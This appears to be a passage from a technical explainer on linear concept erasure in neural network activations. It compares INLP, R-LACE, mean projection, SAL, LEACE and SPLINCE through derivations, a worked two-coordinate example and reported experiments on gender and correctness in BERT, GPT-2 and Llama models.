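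An experiment on tweets varied that correlation directly. The classifier predicted whether a tweet was happy or sad, and the concept was whether its author wrote in African American or Standard American English. Both pairs of classes were the same size throughout, but the share of happy tweets in African American English rose from 50% to 80%:

| Share of happy tweets | Sentiment accuracy before | After | Gap before | After |
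|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 75% | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 78% | 74% | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 81% | 66% | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 84% | 67% | 0.45 | 0.15 |

When the two labels were uncorrelated, removing the concept lowered accuracy by one point. At 80%, it lowered accuracy by 17 points, although some of the original accuracy probably came from using race as a clue to sentiment. Over the first 180 rounds in the 80% case, the classifier lost little accuracy while its gap shrank considerably. After that, both fell faster. Ravfogel and colleagues treat the number of rounds as a setting that users can adjust according to how much accuracy they are willing to lose.

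### Why the number of rounds is not the dimension of the concept

Because INLP needed so many rounds, Ravfogel and colleagues concluded in 2020 that gender occupied dozens to hundreds of directions. But in the two-coordinate example, INLP needs two rounds even though the classes differ only in their means, and the difference between two means is a single direction. The probe points elsewhere because it also compensates for correlated noise. An orthogonal projection that removes a unit vector $w$ changes the mean difference $\delta$ to

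$$\delta - (w \cdot \delta)\,w$$

This is zero only if $w$ and $\delta$ point along the same line. In the example, $\delta = (2,0)$ becomes about $(0.78, 0.98)$, which is 62% as long.

For Gaussian classes that share a covariance $\Sigma$, we can work out how many rounds it takes. The first probe is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$. The second has to be the best classifier at right angles to the first, which makes it a combination of $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ and $\Sigma^{-2}\delta$. Continuing in this way, $m$ rounds remove the subspace spanned by

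$$\Sigma^{-1}\delta,\ \Sigma^{-2}\delta,\ \dots,\ \Sigma^{-m}\delta$$

Accuracy reaches chance exactly when this subspace contains $\delta$. This takes one round for each distinct noise variance along the principal axes on which the class means differ. If the noise has the same variance in every direction, one round is enough. The example needs two rounds because the variances along the two diagonals are 1.8 and 0.2 and the means differ along both. With 768 different variances, it could take 768 rounds to reach exact chance, though accuracy might be close to chance much earlier. The concept is the same in all these cases, so the number of rounds differs only because of the noise.

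Overfitting does not explain the discrepancy either. Ravfogel has pointed out that INLP needs many rounds even when he evaluates the probes on their training data. He and his colleagues set out to prove that INLP was optimal, but found that it isn't optimal for classification.

### R-LACE: training the projection against the probe

That work became Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*. INLP removes the direction that is best for predicting the concept. Their method looks instead for the directions whose removal makes prediction worst, taking into account that a new probe will adapt to whatever remains. If $\mathcal{P}_k$ is the set of orthogonal projections that remove $k$ directions, the aim is to find

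$$\max_{P \in \mathcal{P}_k}\ \min_{\theta}\ \sum_n \ell\big(y_n,\ \theta^\top P x_n\big)$$

Here $\theta$ contains the probe's weights, $y_n$ is the label of activation $x_n$, and $\ell$ is a loss such as cross-entropy. The inner minimum is the loss of the best probe after the projection, and the outer maximum is the largest value of this loss over the allowed projections. Problems of this form are called minimax games. The paper writes the minimum first, but the order above matches its algorithm, which selects projections by the loss of a probe trained afterwards.

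For linear regression with squared error, the problem has an exact solution. Let $X$ be the matrix of activations, one per row, and $y$ the vector of labels, both with their averages subtracted. The best projection removes the single direction $X^\top y$, the covariance between activations and labels. The projected activations have no covariance with the labels, so the best regression weights are zero. No projection can raise the loss higher, because zero weights are always an option.

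INLP with the same loss would first remove the direction of the regression weights, $(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y$, which is proportional to $(1,-0.8)$ in the two-coordinate example. The minimax solution removes the direction of $X^\top y$, which is proportional to $(1,0)$. Unlike INLP, it therefore removes the first coordinate and keeps the second.

The two approaches agree for some other objectives. Partial least squares, for example, finds directions whose covariance with the label is as large as possible. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that removing the direction with the largest covariance also reduces the remaining covariance the most, so removing the best direction at each step is optimal.

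### The relaxation and the algorithm

The paper gives no such formula for cross-entropy, so the algorithm has to find the projection by numerical optimisation. This is difficult because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. For instance, in two dimensions, averaging the projection that keeps only the first coordinate with the one that keeps only the second gives a matrix that halves both. The algorithm therefore searches a larger set, called the Fantope, which contains all the projections and their weighted averages. It consists of the symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and add up to the number of directions kept. (In the paper's formula they add up to the number removed, which is correct for $I - P$ but not for $P$.) The method is called R-LACE, short for relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure.

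Training starts from random weights and a random matrix, and repeats the following steps:

1. Change $\theta$ slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.
2. Change $P$ slightly in the direction that increases it, and make $P$ symmetric.
3. Move $P$ to the nearest matrix in the Fantope. This means subtracting the same number from all the eigenvalues and cutting off the results at 0 and 1, with the number chosen so that they have the right sum. For example, eigenvalues of 1.3 and 0.5 that should add up to 1 become 0.9 and 0.1.

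For the word vectors, this took 50,000 iterations. After every 1,000 batches, the researchers held $P$ fixed, trained a probe to convergence and recorded its loss. They kept the $P$ whose probe had the highest loss, then rounded it to an exact projection that removes $k$ directions.

The two-coordinate example shows that the relaxed problem is not concave in $P$ once the probe has adapted, although the paper describes it as concave, which would make it relatively easy to solve. Removing the first coordinate leaves 50% accuracy and removing the second leaves 84.1%, but halving both leaves the full 95.2%, because a probe can compensate by doubling its weights. The loss midway between the two removals is therefore lower than at either one, whereas a concave function would be at least as high there as the average of the two.

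This makes the periodic checks important. Ravfogel and colleagues report that the loss did not converge smoothly, but in every experiment they eventually found a projection that reduced new probes to majority-class accuracy. The matrix was also close to an exact projection before the final rounding. In one run with $k = 6$, six eigenvalues were close to 1 and the rest were close to 0, as expected for the projection onto the removed subspace.

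### What one direction was enough to remove

On the GloVe vectors, removing one direction with R-LACE reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to almost 50%. With INLP, accuracy was still above the majority-class rate after 20 directions had been removed. The 2022 experiment left out the neutral words, so each round of INLP removed a single direction. Nonlinear classifiers still predicted gender with more than 90% accuracy after R-LACE, compared with 85.0% for the small network after the 35 rounds of INLP in 2020. Removing more directions, as INLP does, may therefore remove some nonlinear information too, even though linear guardedness doesn't require it.

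The loss from removing those directions is clearer in the biographies. Ravfogel and colleagues first reduced the BERT activations to 300 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance. They then removed the gender directions and retrained the profession classifier. Always guessing the more common gender would be 53.5% accurate.

| Directions removed | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Gap |
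|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 79.1% | 0.145 |
| INLP, 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% | 0.137 |
| INLP, 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% | 0.099 |
| R-LACE, 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% | 0.109 |
| R-LACE, 100 | 52.8% | 77.3% | 0.102 |

Removing the first INLP direction had almost no effect, although the probe that supplied it was over 99% accurate. Removing 100 INLP directions reduced gender accuracy about as much as removing one R-LACE direction, but it lowered profession accuracy by 7.2 points instead of 0.3. The number of directions explains only part of this larger drop, since removing 100 R-LACE directions lowered profession accuracy by 1.8 points. INLP's directions must have contained more information about profession.

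Making gender impossible to predict linearly did not always make the classifier much fairer. After the researchers trained all of BERT to predict professions, removing one R-LACE direction reduced gender accuracy from 96.9% to 54.6% but reduced the gap only from 0.123 to 0.117. They conclude that the relation between gender accuracy and the gap is not clear-cut.

They also tried adversarial training, a common alternative in which a second classifier learns to predict gender while BERT learns to predict professions and make that classifier fail. By the end of training, the classifier was less than 55% accurate, but a new linear probe could then predict gender with over 99% accuracy. The classifier's failure had therefore been misleading. A projection could have the same problem, so R-LACE evaluates each one with a newly trained probe.

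Ravfogel and colleagues applied R-LACE directly to the 2,500 pixels of small greyscale photographs of faces, where the effect of a projection is visible. For each of six attributes, including smiles, beards and glasses, removing one direction brought the accuracy of linear classifiers to within one percentage point of always guessing the majority class. After they removed the direction for glasses, every face seemed to be wearing dark glasses. A projection gives every input the same value along the removed direction, and that value may not look like the absence of the concept.

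### The gender direction in GPT-2

Removing the first INLP direction also had little effect in an informal experiment on GPT-2. The experimenter collected sentences about men and women and recorded their activations between layers 23 and 24 of a 48-layer version of the model. A linear probe distinguished the two kinds of sentence with about 95% accuracy. After he removed the probe's direction, a new probe still reached about 90%, and the text that GPT-2 generated hardly changed. This result came from a single round of INLP, not the full procedure. He reports that he had to remove more than five dimensions to affect the model's ability to use the concept.

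Removing one direction found by R-LACE reduced the accuracy of new probes to about 50%. GPT-2 then sometimes wrote "she" where "he" would have been more appropriate. The angle between the two directions was about 53 degrees (a cosine of 0.6), so they were related but far from the same.

In these experiments, the component along the removed direction was set to its median instead of zero. With $d$ as a direction of length 1 and $m$ as the median of $d \cdot x$, the new activation is

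$$x' = x - (d \cdot x - m)\,d$$

Moving each activation's R-LACE component to the other side of the median had a larger effect than setting it to the median. After a prompt about someone called Ezra, the original model used "he" in all three continuations. It used "he" in two when the component was set to the median, and in none when the component was moved to the other side. Three continuations are too few to measure the size of the effect.

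The probe's direction separates the classes cleanly, although the difference between them along it is small. Along the R-LACE direction, the difference is large but the classes overlap more. The experimenter first reported the reverse because he had swapped the titles of two graphs. The mistake did not affect the accuracies or the generated text.

The two-coordinate example has the same pattern. Along the probe's direction, the class means are 1.56 apart and each class has a standard deviation of 0.47. Along the mean difference, the means are 2 apart and each class has a standard deviation of 1. The probe's direction is better for classifying a single activation, but removing it leaves most of the difference between the classes, which a new probe or a later layer can use.

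The experimenter credits this explanation to Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. They found that a single projection based on the class means removes linear separability and changes the rest of the space less than INLP does. They also warn that each additional round of INLP increases the risk of damaging other information.

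The effect on GPT-2's output is weaker evidence than the probe accuracies, because a projection can change the output by damaging the model in general. The experimenter found the same pattern for left-wing versus right-wing politics, and a similar one in GPT-Neo-125M. But in GPT-Neo-125M, the R-LACE direction had extremely large values, and removing it impaired the model on all topics. The experimenter said he wouldn't bet that R-LACE had found GPT-2's concept of gender.

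### Correctness in five language models

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, compared the two methods on a different concept, whether an answer is correct. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, and gave each model both correct and incorrect answers. The activations came from the last token of the answer. These are the AUROC values for predicting correctness before and after removal:

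| | Before | R-LACE | INLP, 32 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.766 | 0.482 | 0.58 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.792 | 0.505 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.941 | 0.479 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.908 | 0.505 | 0.75 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.918 | 0.498 | 0.72 |

R-LACE reduced classifier performance to chance in all five models, but 32 rounds of INLP did not in any of them. Removing INLP's first direction had the largest effect of any round, though it was still small. On GPT-2's training data, it reduced the AUROC from 1.00 to 0.94.

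The perfect score on the training data suggests that overfitting also slowed progress. The best GPT-2 probe reached only 0.80 on held-out questions, so its weights must partly have fitted chance patterns in the training data. Such patterns are easy to fit because GPT-2's activations have 768 coordinates and the training set had at most a few examples per coordinate. When a round removes a direction that partly reflects these patterns, it removes less of the concept.

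Cho and colleagues do not infer the dimension of the concept from these results. For a concept with two values, removing one well-chosen direction is enough to prevent linear prediction, even if the model represents the concept in several dimensions. R-LACE's success is therefore consistent with either a one-dimensional or an eight-dimensional representation, and so is INLP's gradual decline. They estimate that at most five dimensions affect the predicted correctness, using a different method that learns a subspace by swapping its contents between correct and incorrect examples.

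Removing a direction may erase correctness from one dataset but leave it intact in another. Probes trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, a dataset of true and invented answers, while probes trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. The directions for the two datasets were almost at right angles, with an absolute cosine of 0.08. Cho and colleagues tested their interventions only on the kind of data that supplied the directions, so the values near 0.5 apply to correctness as TruthfulQA defines it.

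## Removing a concept in one step with class means and covariance

R-LACE takes thousands of training steps to find a direction whose removal leaves linear classifiers at chance on a two-valued concept. The difference between the two class means is such a direction, and finding it only requires averaging the activations in each class. LEACE removes the same direction but also uses the covariance of the activations to change them as little as possible.

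### Mean projection

Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be the average activations of the two classes, and $\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$ the mean difference. Mean projection, which Haghighatkhah and colleagues introduced, removes this direction with an orthogonal projection:

$$x' = x - \frac{\delta \cdot x}{\delta \cdot \delta}\,\delta$$

After the projection, both class means have a component of zero along $\delta$. They differed only in that direction, so they are now equal. In the two-coordinate example, $\delta = (2,0)$ and the projection maps $(x_1,x_2)$ to $(0,x_2)$. The remaining coordinate has the same distribution in both classes, so one projection reduces the best classifier's accuracy from 95.2% to 50%. INLP took two rounds on the same example and removed both coordinates.

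The usual probe in INLP is a support vector machine, whose direction depends mainly on the examples nearest its boundary, whereas a class mean depends on every example in the class. Haghighatkhah and colleagues point out that the examples deeper inside each class don't affect the probe's direction, so most of them may remain easy to separate after the projection.

They repeated the gender experiments on GloVe vectors. With male, female and neutral words, mean projection removes two directions, one fewer than the number of classes. A linear classifier was then 34.1% accurate, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing and to the 34.9% measured after INLP removed many more directions. For professions predicted from BERT activations, they report that mean projection kept slightly more accuracy than INLP (75.2% against 74.7%) but left a slightly larger true-positive-rate gap (0.083 against 0.065).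 Their INLP figures differ somewhat from those in the table in the previous section.

The experiments also help explain why INLP made the similarities between word vectors agree better with human judgements. Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that mean projection alone did not change this agreement, but adding random projections after it produced the same improvement as INLP. The improvement therefore seems to come from removing many directions of any kind, and to have little to do with gender.

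### Spectral removal for concepts with more than two values

A concept with several values has several mean differences. We can collect them in one matrix by writing each label as a vector $z$ with a 1 in the position of its class and 0 elsewhere. The cross-covariance matrix $\Sigma_{xz}$ contains the covariance of every activation coordinate with every label coordinate. If $p_j$ is the proportion of examples in class $j$ and $\mu$ is the overall mean, then column $j$ is

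$$\mathrm{Cov}(x, z_j) = \mathbb{E}[x z_j] - p_j\,\mu = p_j(\mu_j - \mu)$$

The columns therefore span exactly the directions in which the class means differ. With $k$ classes, at most $k-1$ of these directions are linearly independent, because the class means' deviations from the overall mean, weighted by class size, sum to zero.

Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, find these directions with a singular value decomposition. The first pair of directions is the unit vector $u$ in activation space and the unit vector $v$ in label space that maximize the covariance between $u \cdot x$ and $v \cdot z$. Each later pair maximizes the same covariance, with $u$ and $v$ orthogonal to those in the earlier pairs. A pair's singular value is the size of its covariance. Their method, spectral attribute removal (SAL), uses orthogonal projection to remove the activation directions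 with the largest singular values.

To decide how many directions to remove, Shao and colleagues compare the largest singular value with the largest one that would remain, and stop when the ratio exceeds a chosen threshold. This can leave a direction whose singular value is small but not zero. If SAL removes every direction with a nonzero singular value, the class means become equal, and for two classes it is identical to mean projection.

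However, on the GloVe vectors, removing one direction with SAL did not change a linear classifier's accuracy, and removing a second reduced it to 50.2%. This is surprising because a concept with two values has only one mean difference. The result would make sense if the researchers had not subtracted the overall mean from the vectors, although their derivation assumes a mean of zero. The columns of the matrix would then be proportional to $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ themselves, so the first singular direction could mostly reflect what the two means have in common, and the second their difference.

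### Why equal means are enough, and why they are necessary

Belrose and colleagues prove in *LEACE* that three conditions are equivalent: the activations linearly guard the concept, all the class means are equal, and the activations have zero covariance with the labels. The last two are equivalent because column $j$ of $\Sigma_{xz}$ is $p_j(\mu_j - \mu)$, which is zero for every class exactly when every class mean equals the overall mean.

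Suppose that the means are equal, and take any linear predictor $Wx+b$ and any convex loss $L$. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least its value at the average. Within class $j$, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(Wx+b,\ j)\ \big|\ z=j\big] \;\ge\; L(W\mu_j + b,\ j)$$

The right-hand side is the loss we would get if every member of the class were at the class mean. Since all the means equal $\mu$, the prediction there is the constant $W\mu + b$ for every class. The predictor therefore does no better than this constant, and so no better than the best constant, which is the definition of linear guardedness.

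Now suppose that the activations are guarded. The definition covers every convex loss, so it covers cross-entropy. The best constant predictor under cross-entropy gives each class a probability equal to its proportion $p_j$. We can start from this predictor, with all the weights at zero, and ask whether changing the weights for class $j$ slightly would help. The gradient of the average loss with respect to these weights is

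$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p_j - z_j)\,x\big] = p_j\,\mu - p_j\,\mu_j = p_j(\mu - \mu_j)$$

If this were nonzero, a small step in the opposite direction would lower the loss below that of the best constant predictor, which guardedness rules out. So $\mu_j = \mu$ for every class.

The theorem also gives an exact solution to the cross-entropy problem that R-LACE solves by numerical search. A newly trained probe's loss is at most that of the best constant prediction, and equals it only when the class means are equal. For a concept with two values, the mean difference is the only single direction whose orthogonal removal makes the means equal. R-LACE with one direction therefore approximates mean projection.

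### Equal means do not prevent accurate classification

A cut-off can still separate classes with equal means, as in the skewed example given with the two definitions of guardedness. In a simpler example with two equally frequent classes, class A always has the value 0, while class B has the value 1 three-quarters of the time and −3 the rest. Both classes have a mean of 0, but a cut-off at 0.5 classifies 87.5% of cases correctly.

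A predictor trained with a convex loss can't benefit from this pattern. If it gives higher values a higher score for class B, its predictions improve for the three examples at 1, but the score of the example at −3 moves three times as far in the wrong direction. A logistic classifier with unlimited data would therefore learn a weight of zero and perform at chance. A more accurate classifier exists because accuracy counts the example at −3 as one error, however wrong its score is.

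Haghighatkhah and colleagues describe the same weakness in terms of outliers, because a few distant examples can pull a class mean away from most of its members. They propose replacing the means with Tukey medians. The Tukey depth of a point is the smallest number of examples on one side of any flat boundary through it, counting those on the boundary. The Tukey median is the point with the greatest depth. Once the direction between the two medians is removed, any linear classifier makes at least as many errors as the smaller of their depths.

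This guarantee concerns accuracy directly, but it is weak in high dimensions. A class of $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions always has a point with depth at least $n/(d+1)$, which is only about 25 for 7,500 examples in 300 dimensions. Haghighatkhah and colleagues prove that no method that removes a single direction can guarantee much more in the worst case. They recommend mean projection in practice, since finding the Tukey median also takes a great deal of computation in high dimensions.

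### LEACE: the smallest edit that makes the means equal

An orthogonal projection is only one way to make the class means equal. Consider any edit of the form $r(x) = Px + b$. Its covariance with the labels is $P\,\Sigma_{xz}$, so the edited activations guard the concept exactly when

$$P\,\Sigma_{xz} = 0$$

Many matrices satisfy this condition, including the one that maps every activation to zero. Belrose and colleagues choose the one that changes the activations least, measured by the mean squared distance $\mathbb{E}\,\|r(x)-x\|^2$. They call the result least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE. It has three steps:

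1. Subtract the mean and whiten the activations by multiplying them by $W = \Sigma_{xx}^{-1/2}$, where $\Sigma_{xx}$ is their total covariance matrix.
2. Remove the subspace that the columns of $W\Sigma_{xz}$ span, using an orthogonal projection.
3. Undo the whitening and add the mean back.

As a single formula, this is

$$r(x) = x - W^{+}\,\Pi\,W\,(x-\mu)$$

Here $\Pi$ is the orthogonal projection onto the span of $W\Sigma_{xz}$, and $W^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $W$. If the activations vary in every direction, $W^{+}$ is the ordinary inverse. Otherwise, it undoes the whitening only in the directions where the activations vary, and LEACE leaves the other directions unchanged.

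To see why no other edit of this form is smaller, we can choose axes in the whitened space so that the first few span the subspace correlated with the labels. Each original coordinate, minus its mean, is a weighted sum of the whitened coordinates. The edited coordinate must also be a weighted sum of them, with zero weight on those in the correlated subspace, or it would still be correlated with the labels. Because whitened coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the mean squared change is the sum of the squared changes in the weights. It is smallest when the weights on the other whitened coordinates stay the same, as they do under the three steps.

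This argument treats each original coordinate separately, so it holds however much weight we give to changes in each one. LEACE therefore minimises all such weighted distances at once. Its result also doesn't depend on the units of the coordinates, while the result of mean projection can, because changing the units can change which directions are at right angles.

The projection is orthogonal in the whitened space, but undoing the whitening stretches some directions more than others, so right angles do not generally survive. This is why LEACE is usually an oblique projection. With two classes, the formula simplifies to

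$$r(x) = x - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma_{xx}^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma_{xx}^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

The edit moves each activation along the mean difference $\delta$, by a distance that depends on the activation's score along $\Sigma_{xx}^{-1}\delta$, the weight direction in linear discriminant analysis. (Using the total covariance instead of the within-class covariance changes only the length of this vector.) LEACE therefore uses both candidates for "the concept direction" in the two-coordinate example, the mean difference and the classifier direction.

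### Mean projection and LEACE on the same example

In that example, the total covariance has entries 2, 0.8 and 1, so its determinant is $2 - 0.64 = 1.36$, and

$$\Sigma_{xx}^{-1}\delta = \frac{1}{1.36}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.8 \\ -0.8 & 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \frac{2}{1.36}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

The fraction in the formula becomes $(x_1 - 0.8\,x_2)/2$. Multiplying it by $\delta = (2,0)$ and subtracting the result from $x$ gives

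$$r(x_1, x_2) = (0.8\,x_2,\ x_2)$$

The mean squared change is the mean of $(x_1 - 0.8\,x_2)^2$, which is $2 + 0.64 - 2 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 1.36$. For mean projection, it is the mean of $x_1^2$, which is 2. Both edits leave only information about $x_2$, so no classifier can do better than 50% after either of them. This is how they compare with INLP:

| | Amount depends on | Moves along | $(3,2)$ becomes | Mean squared change | Best accuracy afterwards |
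|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | classifier direction | classifier direction | (2.15, 2.68) | 0.83 | 68% |
| INLP, two rounds | both coordinates | both coordinates | (0, 0) | 3.00 | 50% |
| Mean projection | mean difference | mean difference | (0, 2) | 2.00 | 50% |
| LEACE | classifier direction | mean difference | (1.6, 2) | 1.36 | 50% |

The number 0.8 is also the slope of the best linear prediction of $x_1$ from $x_2$. LEACE replaces $x_1$, the coordinate that differs between the classes, with this prediction. Mean projection replaces it with zero, even when the value of $x_2$ makes a large $x_1$ likely.

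LEACE and the first round of INLP move every activation onto the same line, the nullspace of the classifier. INLP moves each activation by the shortest path, at right angles to the line, but some of the difference between the classes remains along the line. LEACE moves each activation parallel to the difference between the class means, so the two means land on the same point.

An oblique projection can lengthen an individual activation, as when $(0,1)$ becomes $(0.8,1)$ in the example. When Belrose and colleagues erased a concept from every layer of a language model, the activations at certain layers of some models grew until the computation failed. SAL never caused this problem, because an orthogonal projection cannot lengthen a vector. Belrose and colleagues now check whether LEACE has increased the total variance and, if it has, use a weighted average of its matrix and SAL's. Any such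 average still guards the concept, because both matrices map $\Sigma_{xz}$ to zero. In exact arithmetic, LEACE never increases the variance of any coordinate in the data used for fitting, so the check is probably needed only because of rounding errors.

### Edits that use the labels or a nonlinear predictor

LEACE needs labels to estimate the projection, but not to apply it to a new activation. If the label of each activation is available at that point too, an even smaller edit is possible. EleutherAI, one of the organisations behind LEACE, derived this version and named it Oracle LEACE. It predicts the activation from the label by linear regression and keeps only the prediction error, plus the overall mean. For two classes with $z = 0$ or $1$, where $p$ is the proportion with $z=1$, this gives

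$$x' = x + (p - z)\,\delta$$

When the two classes are equally frequent, the edit moves every activation towards the other class by half the difference between the class means. In the two-coordinate example, this distance is 1, so the mean squared change is 1.00 instead of 1.36.

But because the edit depends on the label, it can add information about the concept. Suppose a coordinate is always 0 or 1, and it is 1 for 60% of one class and 40% of another class of equal size. Before the edit, the best possible classifier is 60% accurate. The mean difference is 0.2, so Oracle LEACE subtracts 0.1 from members of the first class and adds 0.1 to members of the second. The first class now has the values −0.1 and 0.9, and the second has 0.1 and 1.1. Both means are 0.5, but a nonlinear classifier can identify every label because the classes no longer share any values.

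In preliminary experiments, EleutherAI found that neural networks trained from scratch on data edited with Oracle LEACE often predicted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. It therefore recommends Oracle LEACE only for editing the activations of a network whose weights stay fixed. Ordinary LEACE can't cause this problem because its output depends only on the activation, so it can't contain more information about the concept than the activation did.

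EleutherAI also derived the smallest edit that may be any function of the activation, without using the label. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that an activation belongs to the class with $z=1$. For two classes, the edit is

$$r(x) = x - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(z)}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}\,\big(f(x) - p\big)\,\delta$$

It again moves the activation along the mean difference, but by an amount that depends on the probability instead of a linear score. In the two-coordinate example, where we can compute the probability exactly, the mean squared change is about 1.17, which is between the values for LEACE and Oracle LEACE. With real activations, we would have to estimate $f$ from data, for example by training a neural network, and EleutherAI considers this the main difficulty.

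### Gender in biographies

Belrose and colleagues compared how much INLP, R-LACE and LEACE changed BERT activations for the biographies. They removed between 1 and 100 directions with INLP and R-LACE, and one with LEACE. Only LEACE brought a gender classifier exactly to chance with a small edit. R-LACE came close, but INLP did not. LEACE was also about a hundred times faster, because it needs only means and covariances, which a program can accumulate in one pass without storing the activations. On new data, the class means are only approximately equal after the edit, so the guarantee is no longer exact.

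They then measured the effect on predicting professions:

| | Profession accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After LEACE | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After LEACE, with the classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

LEACE reduced the gap by more than half but lowered accuracy by two percentage points. The correlation between a profession's gap for women and its share of women also fell, from 0.867 to 0.392. Refitting the profession classifier to the edited activations recovered 0.8 points of accuracy but brought back most of the gap.

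Linear guardedness doesn't rule this out, because the gap compares women and men in the same profession, and gender may still be predictable within a profession. Erasing gender from the activations doesn't determine the size of the gap, so someone who wants a fairer classifier should measure it after the last round of training.

### When the angle of the projection matters

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, prove that the smaller edit often makes no difference after refitting. They consider two projections that remove the same subspace at different angles. If we train a new linear classifier on each set of edited activations, without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) and with a loss that has a unique minimum, the two classifiers make exactly the same predictions.

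In the two-coordinate example, mean projection gives $(0,x_2)$ and LEACE gives $(0.8\,x_2,\ x_2)$. Both depend only on $x_2$, so a linear classifier can compute the same scores from either with different weights. In general, an invertible linear map converts one set of edited activations into the other, so the amount of linear information that survives depends only on the removed subspace.

Regularisation can make the predictions differ. The weight vector needs a length of 1 to produce the score $x_2$ after mean projection, but only $1/\sqrt{1.64} \approx 0.78$ after LEACE. A penalty on large weights therefore discourages using $x_2$ less after LEACE than after mean projection. The angle matters even more if the later layers stay fixed, as they usually do when researchers edit a language model's activations, because their weights aren't retrained for the new coordinates.

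In experiments on biographies, Haghighatkhah and colleagues report a gap of 0.083 after mean projection, while Belrose and colleagues report 0.158 after LEACE with a refitted classifier. The two methods would have given the same result on the same activations without regularisation, so the difference must come largely from the experimental set-ups and doesn't show that mean projection is fairer.

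### Preserving a task label

Since many projections remove the same subspace, we can choose one that preserves something more specific than the distance between activations. Holstege and colleagues preserve the covariance between the activations and a task label $y$, such as the profession. Their method, SPLINCE (SPLICE in an earlier version), finds the projection with the smallest mean squared change that satisfies two conditions:

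$$P\,\Sigma_{xz} = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad P\,\Sigma_{xy} = \Sigma_{xy}$$

The solution is

$$P = W^{+}\,V\,(U^\top V)^{-1}\,U^\top W$$

The columns of $U$ span the subspace orthogonal to the concept directions in the whitened space. The columns of $V$ span the subspace that the projection keeps, which includes the whitened task directions. LEACE is the special case in which $V$ and $U$ span the same subspace, so the two methods give the same projection if the concept and task directions are orthogonal after whitening. If the concept and task subspaces share a direction, the conditions contradict each other and SPLINCE has no solution.

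The edit can also become very large when the concept and task directions are close to each other. In the two-coordinate example, suppose the covariance between the activations and the task label points along $(1,1)$. SPLINCE must remove $(1,0)$ and leave $(1,1)$ unchanged, so it maps $(x_1,x_2)$ to $(x_2,x_2)$. The mean squared change is 1.40, hardly more than for LEACE. But if the task direction is $(1,0.1)$, SPLINCE maps $(x_1,x_2)$ to $(10\,x_2,\ x_2)$, and the mean squared change is 86. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that SPLINCE can distort the activations, and report that it sometimes fails in a model's middle layers.

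They compared SPLINCE with LEACE and SAL on BERT activations for biographies of professors and people in other professions. Gender and profession were correlated to different degrees in the training sets and uncorrelated in the test set. After each projection, they refitted a classifier with regularisation. As the correlation in the training data increased, SPLINCE outperformed the other methods in both overall accuracy and accuracy for the worst-performing combination of gender and profession. The pattern was the same when they removed the language of online comments and predicted whether the comments were toxic. The theorem suggests that any advantage in these tests comes from how the regularisation interacts with the projection, since all three methods remove the same subspace.

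Another experiment kept the models fixed. Each prompt mentions a profession, and three Llama language models continue it with "he" or "she". Every profession has a stereotype score, which is high for "plumber" and low for "nurse", and a factual score, which is high for "waiter" and low for "waitress". Holstege and colleagues aimed to remove the stereotype score's influence from each model's last layer while preserving the factual score's influence. They used a regression to estimate, for each score, the factor by which a one-point increase multiplies the odds of "he" over "she".

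All three methods removed most of the stereotype's influence. The odds originally rose by a factor of between 3.59 and 3.98, and afterwards by a factor of between 0.79 and 0.88, where 1 would mean no influence. The factors for the factual score differed much more:

| | Original | SAL | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.2 | 4.81 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
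| Llama 3 8B | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

LEACE preserved more of the factual influence than SAL in every model, as we would expect from a smaller edit. SPLINCE had the highest factors of the three methods, but it made the two Llama 2 models rely more on factual gender than they originally had, and Llama 3 less. Preserving the exact covariance with a label therefore does not preserve how much the model uses that information. SPLINCE improved accuracy more than the other methods in two of the three models on a test of whether a model can tell which profession a pronoun refers to. Holstege and colleagues say they have no theory of when preserving the covariance should help.

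In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) try to reduce the overlap between the concept and the task before removing the concept. They measure how much harder it becomes to predict one concept after LEACE erases another. They then train a transformation of the activations that lowers this interference, and apply existing erasure methods to the result. Accuracy for the worst-performing group increased by an average of 21.89 points, while the concept remained about as predictable as before. This may be useful for building a classifier, but it is less informative about where the original network represents the concept, because the transformation changes the activations first.

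### Steering as a special case of LEACE

Researchers also steer generative models by adding a multiple of the mean difference to the activations while the model produces its output. EleutherAI argues in a post that this direction is the best choice in the worst case, when we don't know how the model reads the concept from its activations. The proof about equal means suggests why. With an ordinary classification loss, a linear score can predict the concept better than a constant only if the score is higher on average for examples with the concept than for those without it. Moving an activation along the mean difference therefore raises every such score.

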